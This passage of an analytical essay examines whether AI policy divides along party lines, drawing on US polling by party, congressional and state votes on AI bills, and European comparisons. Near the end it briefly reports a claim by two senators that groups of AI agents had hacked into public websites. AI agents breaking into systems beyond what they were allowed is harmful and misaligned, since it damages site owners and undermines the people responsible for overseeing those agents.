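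Woodard replies that people often get their values from their party, so the party is not simply working out how to achieve what they already wanted. She cites evidence that many people choose a policy with a party's label over one closer to their stated values. Relying on party labels also tends to help well-informed voters, who need it least, and to mislead those who know little. Her evidence is mostly American, and she notes that it may not apply elsewhere. She also accepts that relying on members of one's own party could be reasonable if they really did share one's values and were trusted for that reason.

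Following a party works only if the party has a considered position, and both parties are internally divided on AI. A Republican who trusts Republicans still has to choose between Josh Hawley and David Sacks, and a Democrat between Bernie Sanders and Gavin Newsom. To choose well, they would need to know something about the policies.

As a middle course, Woodard suggests that people study the few issues they care about most and hold weaker opinions on the rest. A parent might look carefully at rules for children's chatbots, rely on a trusted specialist about chip exports, and admit to having no firm view on liability. This still involves trust, but the parent can choose a different adviser for each subject. Following a party remains a reasonable way to vote for somebody with very little time, but it is a poor reason to feel sure about a particular AI law.

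### Voting for parties and working with allies

Voters cannot choose one party's testing rules and another's position on open weights. Verlan Lewis (2025), in *Democrats and Republicans are not Polarized on a Left-Right Spectrum*, calls a party platform a basket of positions that changes from one election to the next. A voter can prefer one basket because it holds more of what they want, without thinking that everything in it is good. Someone who agrees with the Democrats on five AI questions and the Republicans on three can vote Democratic and still write to a Democratic senator about the three. They may also give some AI questions more weight than others, and other issues more weight than AI. Citizens can often take a position on a single policy between elections, in primaries and on local ballots.

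The problem is harder for legislators because one bill may combine several policies. If a bill blocks state AI laws and creates national safety rules, anyone who votes for it has to accept both. Legislators still need to judge each part separately to decide whether the combination is worth supporting.

A more serious objection from campaigners is that a movement without permanent allies may win nothing. Parties reward loyalty, and a group that helps Republicans on one bill and Democrats on the next may find that neither defends it. The available alliances also combine several positions. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances. One joins progressive Democrats with populist Republicans who want to curb technology companies and limit the pace of AI development. The other joins pragmatic members of both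 parties who want faster adoption and American leadership. A safety group that wants strong testing and also wants AI to spread quickly through medicine would not fit comfortably in either.

Judging policies separately can help a movement decide which ones it wants, but it still has to work out how to get them passed. A group may decide that a moratorium on data centres does nothing for safety and support one anyway, in return for votes on a testing bill. That can be a sensible trade, but there is a danger that members will later forget it was a trade and begin to defend the moratorium as a safety measure. Belonging to a camp can also distort how a movement measures success. Anton Leicht, who wants more cooperation between the sides, warned safety advocates in 2026 against thinking that they were winning "just because your favorite rival is losing".

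### Why this is not centrism

Someone who judges each policy on its merits may end up at one extreme, unlike a centrist, who looks for a position between the parties. Some policies are much better or worse than the alternatives, and Yudkowsky explicitly warns against choosing the midpoint between whichever two positions get the most attention. He has called for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, which is about as far from a compromise as anyone in the debate has gone.

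Holding a mix of left-wing and right-wing opinions doesn't prove that someone thinks independently either. Joshi imagines a man who forms his political views by reading tea leaves and ends up with four conservative opinions and five liberal ones. Joshi's argument against partisans doesn't apply to him, but his opinions are still irrational.

Someone can also consider every case separately and still agree with one side every time. Suppose each of 1,000 careful people has a 70 percent chance of agreeing with the Democrats on each of the eight questions, independently of the others. About 58 of them will agree with the party on all eight (0.7⁸ is about 5.8 percent). It would be unfair to accuse those 58 of following the party line. But if 900 of the 1,000 agreed on all eight, either the questions share premises or many of the 900 are taking their answers from the party.

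A better check for an individual is to ask what would change their mind about a single policy. Someone who favours compulsory testing might say they would drop it if the tests turned out not to predict which models people misuse. That discovery would give them no reason to change their view of children's chatbots or chip exports. If they cannot give up one position without feeling disloyal, they are probably defending a side. Day (2026) was willing to risk that feeling when he published *The Left Is Right About AI* in *The American Conservative*, urging readers not to let polarisation stop them from thinking carefully about the technology.

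## What voters of each party think about AI

Most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States worry about AI and want the government to do more about it. Democrats are usually more worried, but the partisan gap, meaning the difference in percentage points between the Democrats and Republicans who hold an opinion, is 1 point in one poll and 29 in another. The polls were taken on different dates and cover opinions that a person can hold separately, such as worrying about AI, wanting a pause, and trusting either party to arrange one.

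### The record up to 2025

For several years Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2025 the two parties were about equally concerned. Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that about 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023. In June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, the figures were 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats. The Democratic figure had risen steadily from 31 percent in 2021, while the Republican figure had fallen since 2023.

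Trump replaced Biden as president between the last two surveys, which may have reassured some Republicans. In another Pew survey, of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans. Many respondents probably had the Trump administration in mind when they answered about the United States. The survey is therefore consistent with the change of president having reassured Republicans, but does not prove it.

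In a nationally representative poll that the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran in April 2025, 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans supported strict government regulation of AI. Despite this gap, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues concluded in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that the parties were "of one mind", because party had no significant effect on support once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology.

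That conclusion is too strong, because most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. The result suggests that a conservative Democrat and a conservative Republican from similar backgrounds would give similar answers. Democrats and Republicans as a whole still differed by 12 points, although majorities of both parties wanted strict rules.

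### How worried voters are

By 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). An Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September found a gap of about the same size, with 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

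Most Republicans can think AI is moving too fast while fewer than a third call its risks very serious, because the second statement is stronger. The size of the gap between the parties also depends on which answers are counted. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll survey of 1,397 adults in March, found that 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. Including people who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89 and 78 percent and narrows the gap to 11 points.

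The parties' voters are closer on whether AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September. In that poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About 17 percent of the public were "almost certain" that it could, with Harris and Trump voters equally likely to hold that view. These figures are only roughly comparable with polls that sort people by party, because sorting by last vote leaves out people who did not vote and counts those who have since changed sides with their old party.

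How much more Democrats worry about AI than Republicans do depends on the subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one from February and March and the other from June and July. Respondents predicted AI's effect on various parts of American life over the next ten years. The gap was widest on the environment, an issue that divided the parties long before AI, with 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expecting harm. The figures were 66 and 50 percent on jobs, and 74 and 65 percent on privacy. The parties did not differ on medical research, where 57 percent of each expected AI to help.

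Democrats and Republicans differ very little on keeping AI under human control, the concern most particular to AI safety. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure this. The shares were similar in both parties, as they were for protecting workers. This is some of the best evidence against calling AI safety a left-wing cause among voters, though voters who agree that control matters need not support any particular law.

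### Support for rules

Majorities in both parties support reviewing advanced AI models before release. On 10 and 11 June, about a week after Trump signed his order for a voluntary process, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they would support a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before wide release. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents said they would. The group's earlier poll had found bipartisan support for Biden's order.

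Few Republican voters want no regulation at all. In May, Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that only 13 percent of Trump voters thought the federal government should stay out and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies. Those two answers include a wide range of policies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has its own proposals for a national AI policy, so a person who chose "broad principles" might want something close to what the industry wants.

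The gap is wider when pollsters ask about the government's record. Quinnipiac asked in March whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI", and 88 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans said it was not. That 29-point gap is more than twice the one in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Democrats may simply want more regulation, but respondents may also have been judging a government led by Trump. A Republican who favours testing may be reluctant to say that the administration has failed, and 18 percent of Republicans gave no opinion, compared with 6 percent of Democrats. Even so, dissatisfaction was widespread by the autumn, when most voters wanted new regulations, according to a Reuters/Ipsos finding quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

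In Annenberg's first survey, 52 percent of respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI, 15 percent wanted state governments to, and the rest were unsure. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to want federal leadership (47 percent against 57), but no more likely to want state leadership. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 62 percent of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. These opinions are compatible, since someone can want Congress to set the main rules and the states to keep the right to add their own. Neither question alone therefore shows that the public supports one side in the dispute over federal preemption.

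Holding companies liable for AI harms is also popular, but support depends on what the AI did. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people about when companies should face major fines or penalties. About 70 percent said they should if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide or gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was 58 percent for a serious error in a legal case and 43 percent for wrong help with a student's homework.

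### Slowing down, China and other costs

Most of these questions mention a benefit, such as safety, but no drawbacks. When pollsters do mention a drawback, the answers depend heavily on which one. Delay alone evidently puts few people off. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second survey published on 30 September, found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

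More people care about the risk of falling behind China, especially Republicans. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary of its September poll, in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The public was split on whether to slow down and "potentially fall behind" to reduce the danger, and Trump voters gave more weight to keeping the lead. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China.

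A Fox News poll in December 2025 found more support for caution than Politico's did. Eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks of AI, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Fox gave a benefit for each option, whereas Politico's question mentioned a loss from slowing down. Public opinion may also have changed in the nine months between the polls, but the wording alone could account for much of the difference.

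In the same Politico poll, 58 percent of Harris voters agreed that AI is now so advanced that developers should pause, while 28 percent preferred to continue building powerful AI for its benefits. Trump voters were more evenly split, but more of them also favored a pause (44 percent) than continuing (40 percent).

The gap is smaller when the choice is abstract. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked whether they put safety or innovation first, and 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans chose safety. But people worry less about losing innovation than about losing a race with China, and AP-NORC found Democrats and Republicans about equally likely to call promoting innovation important. Safety and innovation also don't always conflict, since a new method of testing models is an innovation that improves safety.

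### Which party voters trust

Worry about AI has not given either party a clear advantage. Four polls from 2026 asked which party people trusted more, or thought would do better, on AI, and the results were mixed. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September New York Times/Siena poll that put Republicans ahead by 2 points, within the margin of error. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 9 points in early October, and an earlier Fox News survey put them ahead by 5, also within the margin of error.

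| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, earlier in 2026 | 51 percent | 46 percent | Almost none |
| New York Times/Siena, September (Rothschild) | 40 percent | 42 percent | 18 percent |
| AP-NORC, September (Labow) | 23 percent | 21 percent | 39 percent neither, most of the rest both equally |
| Navigator Research, October | 32 percent | 23 percent | 44 percent neither or unsure |

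The last column explains much of the disagreement between the polls. When nearly everybody names a party, as in the Fox poll, people with no real opinion about AI are probably naming the party they usually support. When a poll makes it easy to answer "neither", many of them do. Navigator also asked about "Trump and Republicans" together, so the president's unpopularity may have lowered the Republican figure. AP-NORC asked about the two parties without mentioning him and found them almost level.

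That many people trust neither party on AI is a more reliable finding than either party's lead. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. An NBC News poll described by Smith (2026), in *Poll*, found in March that voters did not think either party was handling AI well. Navigator found that 44 percent trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20 percent on immigration and 26 percent on jobs and the economy. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half the Democrats and half the Republicans thought their own party would do better on AI.

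Republican voters have not all adopted Trump's position on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, while 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were unsure. Democrats were much more certain, and 86 percent disapproved of his handling of AI. Many Republicans may not know what the president's AI policy is, so they could still come to support or oppose it.

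### Whether the parties have moved apart

Polls can show whether the partisan gap on AI has changed only if they repeat the same question, and few pollsters have published repeated questions with results by party. In April 2025, the University of Massachusetts asked whether the government should regulate AI strictly and found a 12-point gap between the parties. Eleven months later, Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI and found a 29-point gap. Because the questions differed, these results don't show that the gap grew.

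| Question | Earlier survey | Later survey | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023: Democrats 46, Republicans 59 | June 2025: Democrats 51, Republicans 50 | 13 points, then 1 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026: Democrats 77, Republicans 53 | June–July 2026: Democrats 80, Republicans 58 | 24 points, then 22 |
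| AI's effect on the country will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026: Democrats 45, Republicans 38 | June–July 2026: Democrats 41, Republicans 36 | 7 points, then 5 |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026: Democrats 57, Republicans 39 | June–July 2026: Democrats 69, Republicans 54 | 18 points, then 15 |

The gap did not widen on any of these questions. Annenberg's evidence is fairly good because 93 percent of the people in its first survey also took part in the second. But each survey had only about 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans, so small changes in the gap mean little. The margin of error for a change would be nearly 10 points if the two samples were separate, and it is somewhat smaller because most of the people were the same. The surveys therefore rule out a sudden split between the parties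 that spring, but not a slow one.

Of the attitudes Annenberg measured more than once, only opposition to data centres changed significantly for the public as a whole. It rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, with increases in both parties, so an issue can become much more heated without becoming more partisan.

Surveys found Republicans more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, but by 2026 this had reversed. The surveys don't show whether the gap grew after July, when the public warnings from AI companies and Trump's attacks on them might have had an effect, because the large gaps in the September polls come from questions with no matching earlier result for each party.

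Navigator found that 55 percent of Republicans had a favourable view of AI in December 2025. That share fell to 47 percent in September 2026, when the warnings were in the news, and returned to 54 percent in October. Republican opinion hardly changed between December and October, so comparing only September with October would exaggerate how much Republicans warmed to AI.

Small differences in question wording can also look like changes in opinion. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a January 2026 survey in which voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast. In September, AP-NORC asked about the development of AI and found more concern among young people. Opinion may have shifted between the two polls, but they also asked about different things. A pensioner may dislike using a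 bank's chatbot and have no view on how quickly laboratories should train new models.

### Pollsters with a cause

Some of the organisations that publish these polls also want to change policy. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), based on a January survey of 2,830 likely voters, quotes an AI Policy Network official saying "we need AI legislation now". Navigator, a progressive project, also advises on political messages. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal preemption, and Toscano was among the conservatives who asked Trump for mandatory testing.

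Pollsters can influence results by choosing which questions to ask and which to publish. The part of the AI Policy Institute's question that the newspaper quotes does not mention delay, expense or the risk of falling behind China. The best check on such polls is to compare them with polls by organisations that have no stake in the outcome. Annenberg found that 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Quinnipiac found overwhelming support for safety standards that slow development. The claim that most Republican voters want more oversight therefore does not depend on the campaigners' polls, although the exact level of support for pre-release review is less certain.

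Toscano and Stone say they tried to word every question neutrally, and mention that several respondents complained of a bias in favour of AI. Those complaints are weak reassurance, because people who strongly dislike AI might find any neutral question too favourable to it. The institute's surveys show how much the choice of question matters. An earlier one found nine-to-one support for stopping companies from making sexual chatbots for minors. The new survey's question covered AI friends and companions for children in general, and 63 percent of respondents were opposed, including some who would allow exceptions.

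In an experiment within the new survey, Toscano and Stone told each respondent about a candidate for Congress whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. They then asked whether the position would make the respondent more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. Republican voters nationally were close to neutral on preemption, although the institute's earlier polls had found it very unpopular in both parties. In strongly Republican states they opposed Republican candidates who supported it, but in Democratic states they preferred such candidates, perhaps because they expected their own legislatures to pass laws they would dislike. Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's predictions of their own votes too literally.

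### Britain and other countries

Most of this evidence is American, and left and right may divide over AI differently elsewhere. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) analysed a British survey about eight uses of AI. It compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third. The libertarian-authoritarian scale comes from British Social Attitudes, a long-running survey, and mainly measures views on authority and tradition, so "libertarian" here does not mean a supporter of free markets, as it often does in America.

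For each use, the researchers subtracted people's concern from the benefit they saw, which gave a score between −3 and +3. People on the right were more positive about most uses, but the difference varied widely from use to use.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
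| Deciding who qualifies for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Left and right disagreed most about AI systems used in policing and welfare, and did not disagree about driverless cars. Authoritarians liked facial recognition much more than libertarians did, but were more hostile to driverless cars. These disagreements are mostly about the police, the welfare state and personal choice, with AI as the tool involved. The survey's list includes neither biological weapons nor loss of control, so its results are better evidence on the politics of AI ethics than on that of AI safety.

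Views on regulation were much closer. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI technologies being used, 76 percent of people on the left and 70 percent on the right chose laws that ban some uses and guide the rest. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for income, education and other characteristics, but income and digital skills were more strongly related to the answers than political leaning was. These answers don't necessarily show support for such laws, since a person might feel more comfortable with a law in place but still think it would cost too much.

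Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They asked how much people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". Support was strong in every country, and left–right ideology made no significant difference. People who thought AI was risky or who knew more about it were more supportive.

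The researchers then showed people pairs of imaginary proposals and asked them to choose one. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected the choice. Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while in China the preference was too small to be statistically significant. Left-wing and right-wing respondents again made similar choices.

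Lundgren and Tallberg combined the seven countries to test the effect of ideology, so a real divide in one country could disappear in the average. "Left" also means different things in China and Brazil. Their findings suggest that being on the right does not in itself make people oppose AI rules, but they do not refute the American polls in which Democrats and Republicans differ. The hypothetical proposals also had no party labels, whereas American voters will usually hear which party is behind a bill before they judge it.

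## How lawmakers and parties have lined up on AI bills

Members of Congress divide over AI by party more clearly than voters do. In June 2026 Anusha Mathur collected members' public statements and bills for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* and found enough to classify 256 members. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent in either party held the other party's majority view.

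Mathur's categories were loose. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after their staff protested that the members' views were more nuanced. The categories also combined several questions. A member could count as critical for defending state AI laws and as positive for wanting faster permits for power lines, although a person can want both.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member separately on each subject, from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Party predicted a member's position only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Averages can hide divisions within a party, since one split evenly between 1s and 5s scores the same as one made up of 3s. Even so, the scorecard suggests that much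 of the gap Mathur found may come from views on data centres rather than on AI models.

The parties differ more in what they fear from advanced AI than in how seriously they take it. *What Washington says about AGI*, a January 2026 analysis by Zephaniah Roe, used language models to find and score statements by members of Congress. It named 21 members who took artificial general intelligence seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. By its descriptions, six of the ten Republicans were mainly or only worried about losing a race to China, compared with one of the ten Democrats. That Democrat, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, was calling for a pause by the end of the year.

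All three tallies rest on somebody's reading of what politicians say. Votes are harder evidence, but Congress has held very few on AI.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

The best-known vote concerned a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. House Republicans put it into President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed in May 2025 by 215 to 214. No Democrat voted for the bill. Members were voting on the whole bill, so the party split is weak evidence of their views on the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had.

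On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) notes that the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures.

The fight had been much closer than the result. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, had reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, its loudest Republican critic. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, the deal would have cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. Advocacy groups then attacked the new wording for a loophole that they said would leave Tennessee without its protections for children and artists, according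 to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to delete the provision.

Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to Sentinel Colorado. His claim about the votes is plausible, because even if all 47 Democrats voted to delete the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to join them. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine sponsored the amendment to delete it, and Josh Hawley had opposed the moratorium for weeks. The outcome therefore depended on a few senators, and any result from 51–49 to 100–0 would have deleted the moratorium.

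Once the deal had collapsed, senators who liked the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. They would have lost anyway, and an opponent could have accused them of siding with technology companies against children. Hendrix (2025) reports in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* that Cruz himself urged the Senate to remove it. Republicans also had a reason to remove it that had little to do with AI. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the moratorium had made some conservatives reluctant to vote for the president's bill, and removing it solved that problem.

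So the vote shows that this moratorium had lost its majority, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. The opposition outside the Senate is better evidence of bipartisan agreement, because it formed before anyone knew how the vote would go. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which presents Cantwell's side of the argument, reports that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed it.

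### Republican states against a Republican president

In late 2025, Republican leaders tried again to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. Trump then signed his executive order of 11 December. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered burdensome, and agencies to look for federal funds they could withhold from states that kept those laws. It also called for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own purchases.

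The order set the president against politicians in his own party. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who had already called preemption federal overreach, replied that an executive order could not override a state legislature, and kept promoting his own AI rules. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who used to work at Google, introduced a bill to make frontier developers publish safety and child-protection plans. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Republican leaders opposing the bill.

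Party is a poor guide to whether a state regulates AI. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, signed a law in 2025 against AI systems designed to incite violence, self-harm or unlawful discrimination. Tennessee's legislature voted unanimously in 2024 to protect singers from AI copies of their voices. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, but replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that mostly requires companies to tell people when they use AI for decisions about matters such as jobs and housing.

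Party better predicts which states pass laws about catastrophic risk. California and New York, where Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office, were the first two states to pass such laws for frontier models.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047 divided Democrats among themselves more than it divided them from Republicans. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down, a requirement that alarmed supporters of open-weight models. Only one state senator voted against it in May 2024, but nine did in the final vote in August. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16. Democrats held 62 of the 80 seats there, so at least 14 of them voted against it or abstained.

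The bill's most prominent opponents were also Democrats. Nancy Pelosi criticised it, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom, another Democrat, to veto it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people would use them.

Wiener returned the next year with SB 53, which required disclosure and dropped most of the provisions companies had fought over. The state Senate gave it final approval by 29 to 8. The chamber had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, so the result was close to a party-line split, though the totals don't show who voted which way. The concessions may therefore have won over Democrats but not Republicans, making the weaker bill more partisan than the earlier one.

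New York's RAISE Act had two Democratic sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, but many Republicans supported it. In June 2025 it passed the state Senate by 58 to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 seats in the Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the legislature's leaders agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

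| Vote | Sponsors | Result | Did party predict the side taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Assembly, August 2024 | Democrat | 48–16 | Partly, since at least 14 Democrats withheld their votes |
| Budget bill with the moratorium, US House, May 2025 | Republicans | 215–214 | Almost completely, but the vote was on the whole budget |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate, June 2025 | Democrats | 58–1 | No |
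| Removing the moratorium, US Senate, July 2025 | Both parties | 99–1 | No |
| SB 53, California Senate, September 2025 | Democrat | 29–8 | Probably |

### Britain and the European Union

European parties have not divided over AI safety the way American parties have. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The socialist, green and far-left groups held about 250 of its 705 seats, so at least half of the votes in favour came from the centre, the right or independents. The two members who steered the law through were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal.

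In 2023 Britain's Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first international summit on AI safety and founded the government's AI Safety Institute. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. In office it kept the institute but delayed a bill, and at the Paris summit in February 2025 it joined the Trump administration in refusing to sign the declaration. The British parties' actions mostly don't fit a pattern in which the left regulates and the right resists. The American pattern may owe more to Trump and his allies in the technology industry than to left-wing or right-wing thought.

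### Congress after the call to slow down

Some of the calls for restraint in 2026 came from inside the AI industry. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September, the heads of the leading laboratories made their own appeals. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also said publicly that they feared their products could threaten human existence.

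Most of the resistance came from Republican leaders. Trump told an audience in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising things "that won't happen", Basu reports. He then asked in an online post when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium and instead proposed a meeting of the president, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI labs. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but did not want Congress to rush into rules it did not yet understand.

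Other Republicans were more receptive. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Hawley was already investigating the existential risk from AI. Thune was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report what they found.

Democrats reacted more urgently but had no common plan. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called a meeting to discuss what to do, and former president Barack Obama privately urged the party to make AI a priority. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a special committee with the power to summon witnesses. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews.

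By then the two chambers had dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main safety proposals had the following sponsors.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violations |
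| Federal evaluation programme | Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the government assess and monitor AI systems |
| Catastrophic-risk testing | Thune (Republican), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| "Kill switch" bill | Nathaniel Moran (Republican), Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Make companies build in a way for people to shut systems down |
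| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Set national rules for AI |

Of these bills, only the ban lacked a Republican sponsor. A separate bill from Sanders for a moratorium on data centres also had none. Child safety, too, attracted both parties. Reason, a libertarian magazine, lists Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, among the senators behind a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

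Bipartisan sponsorship shows only that at least one member of each party likes a bill, and sponsors often look for a partner from the other party to make a bill appear moderate. Hawley and Blumenthal gave a more substantial reason for working together in their letter to congressional leaders. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they cited recent incidents in which groups of AI agents had hacked into public websites, and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

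Nobody knows how the parties would have voted on these proposals, because Congress passed none of them before the election. Johnson let the House leave for six weeks without acting. The record of existing votes is also skewed, because leaders rarely schedule a vote that would split their own party. The AI bills that reach the floor tend to be ones almost everyone accepts. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025, against the publication of intimate images without consent, passed the House 409 to 2.

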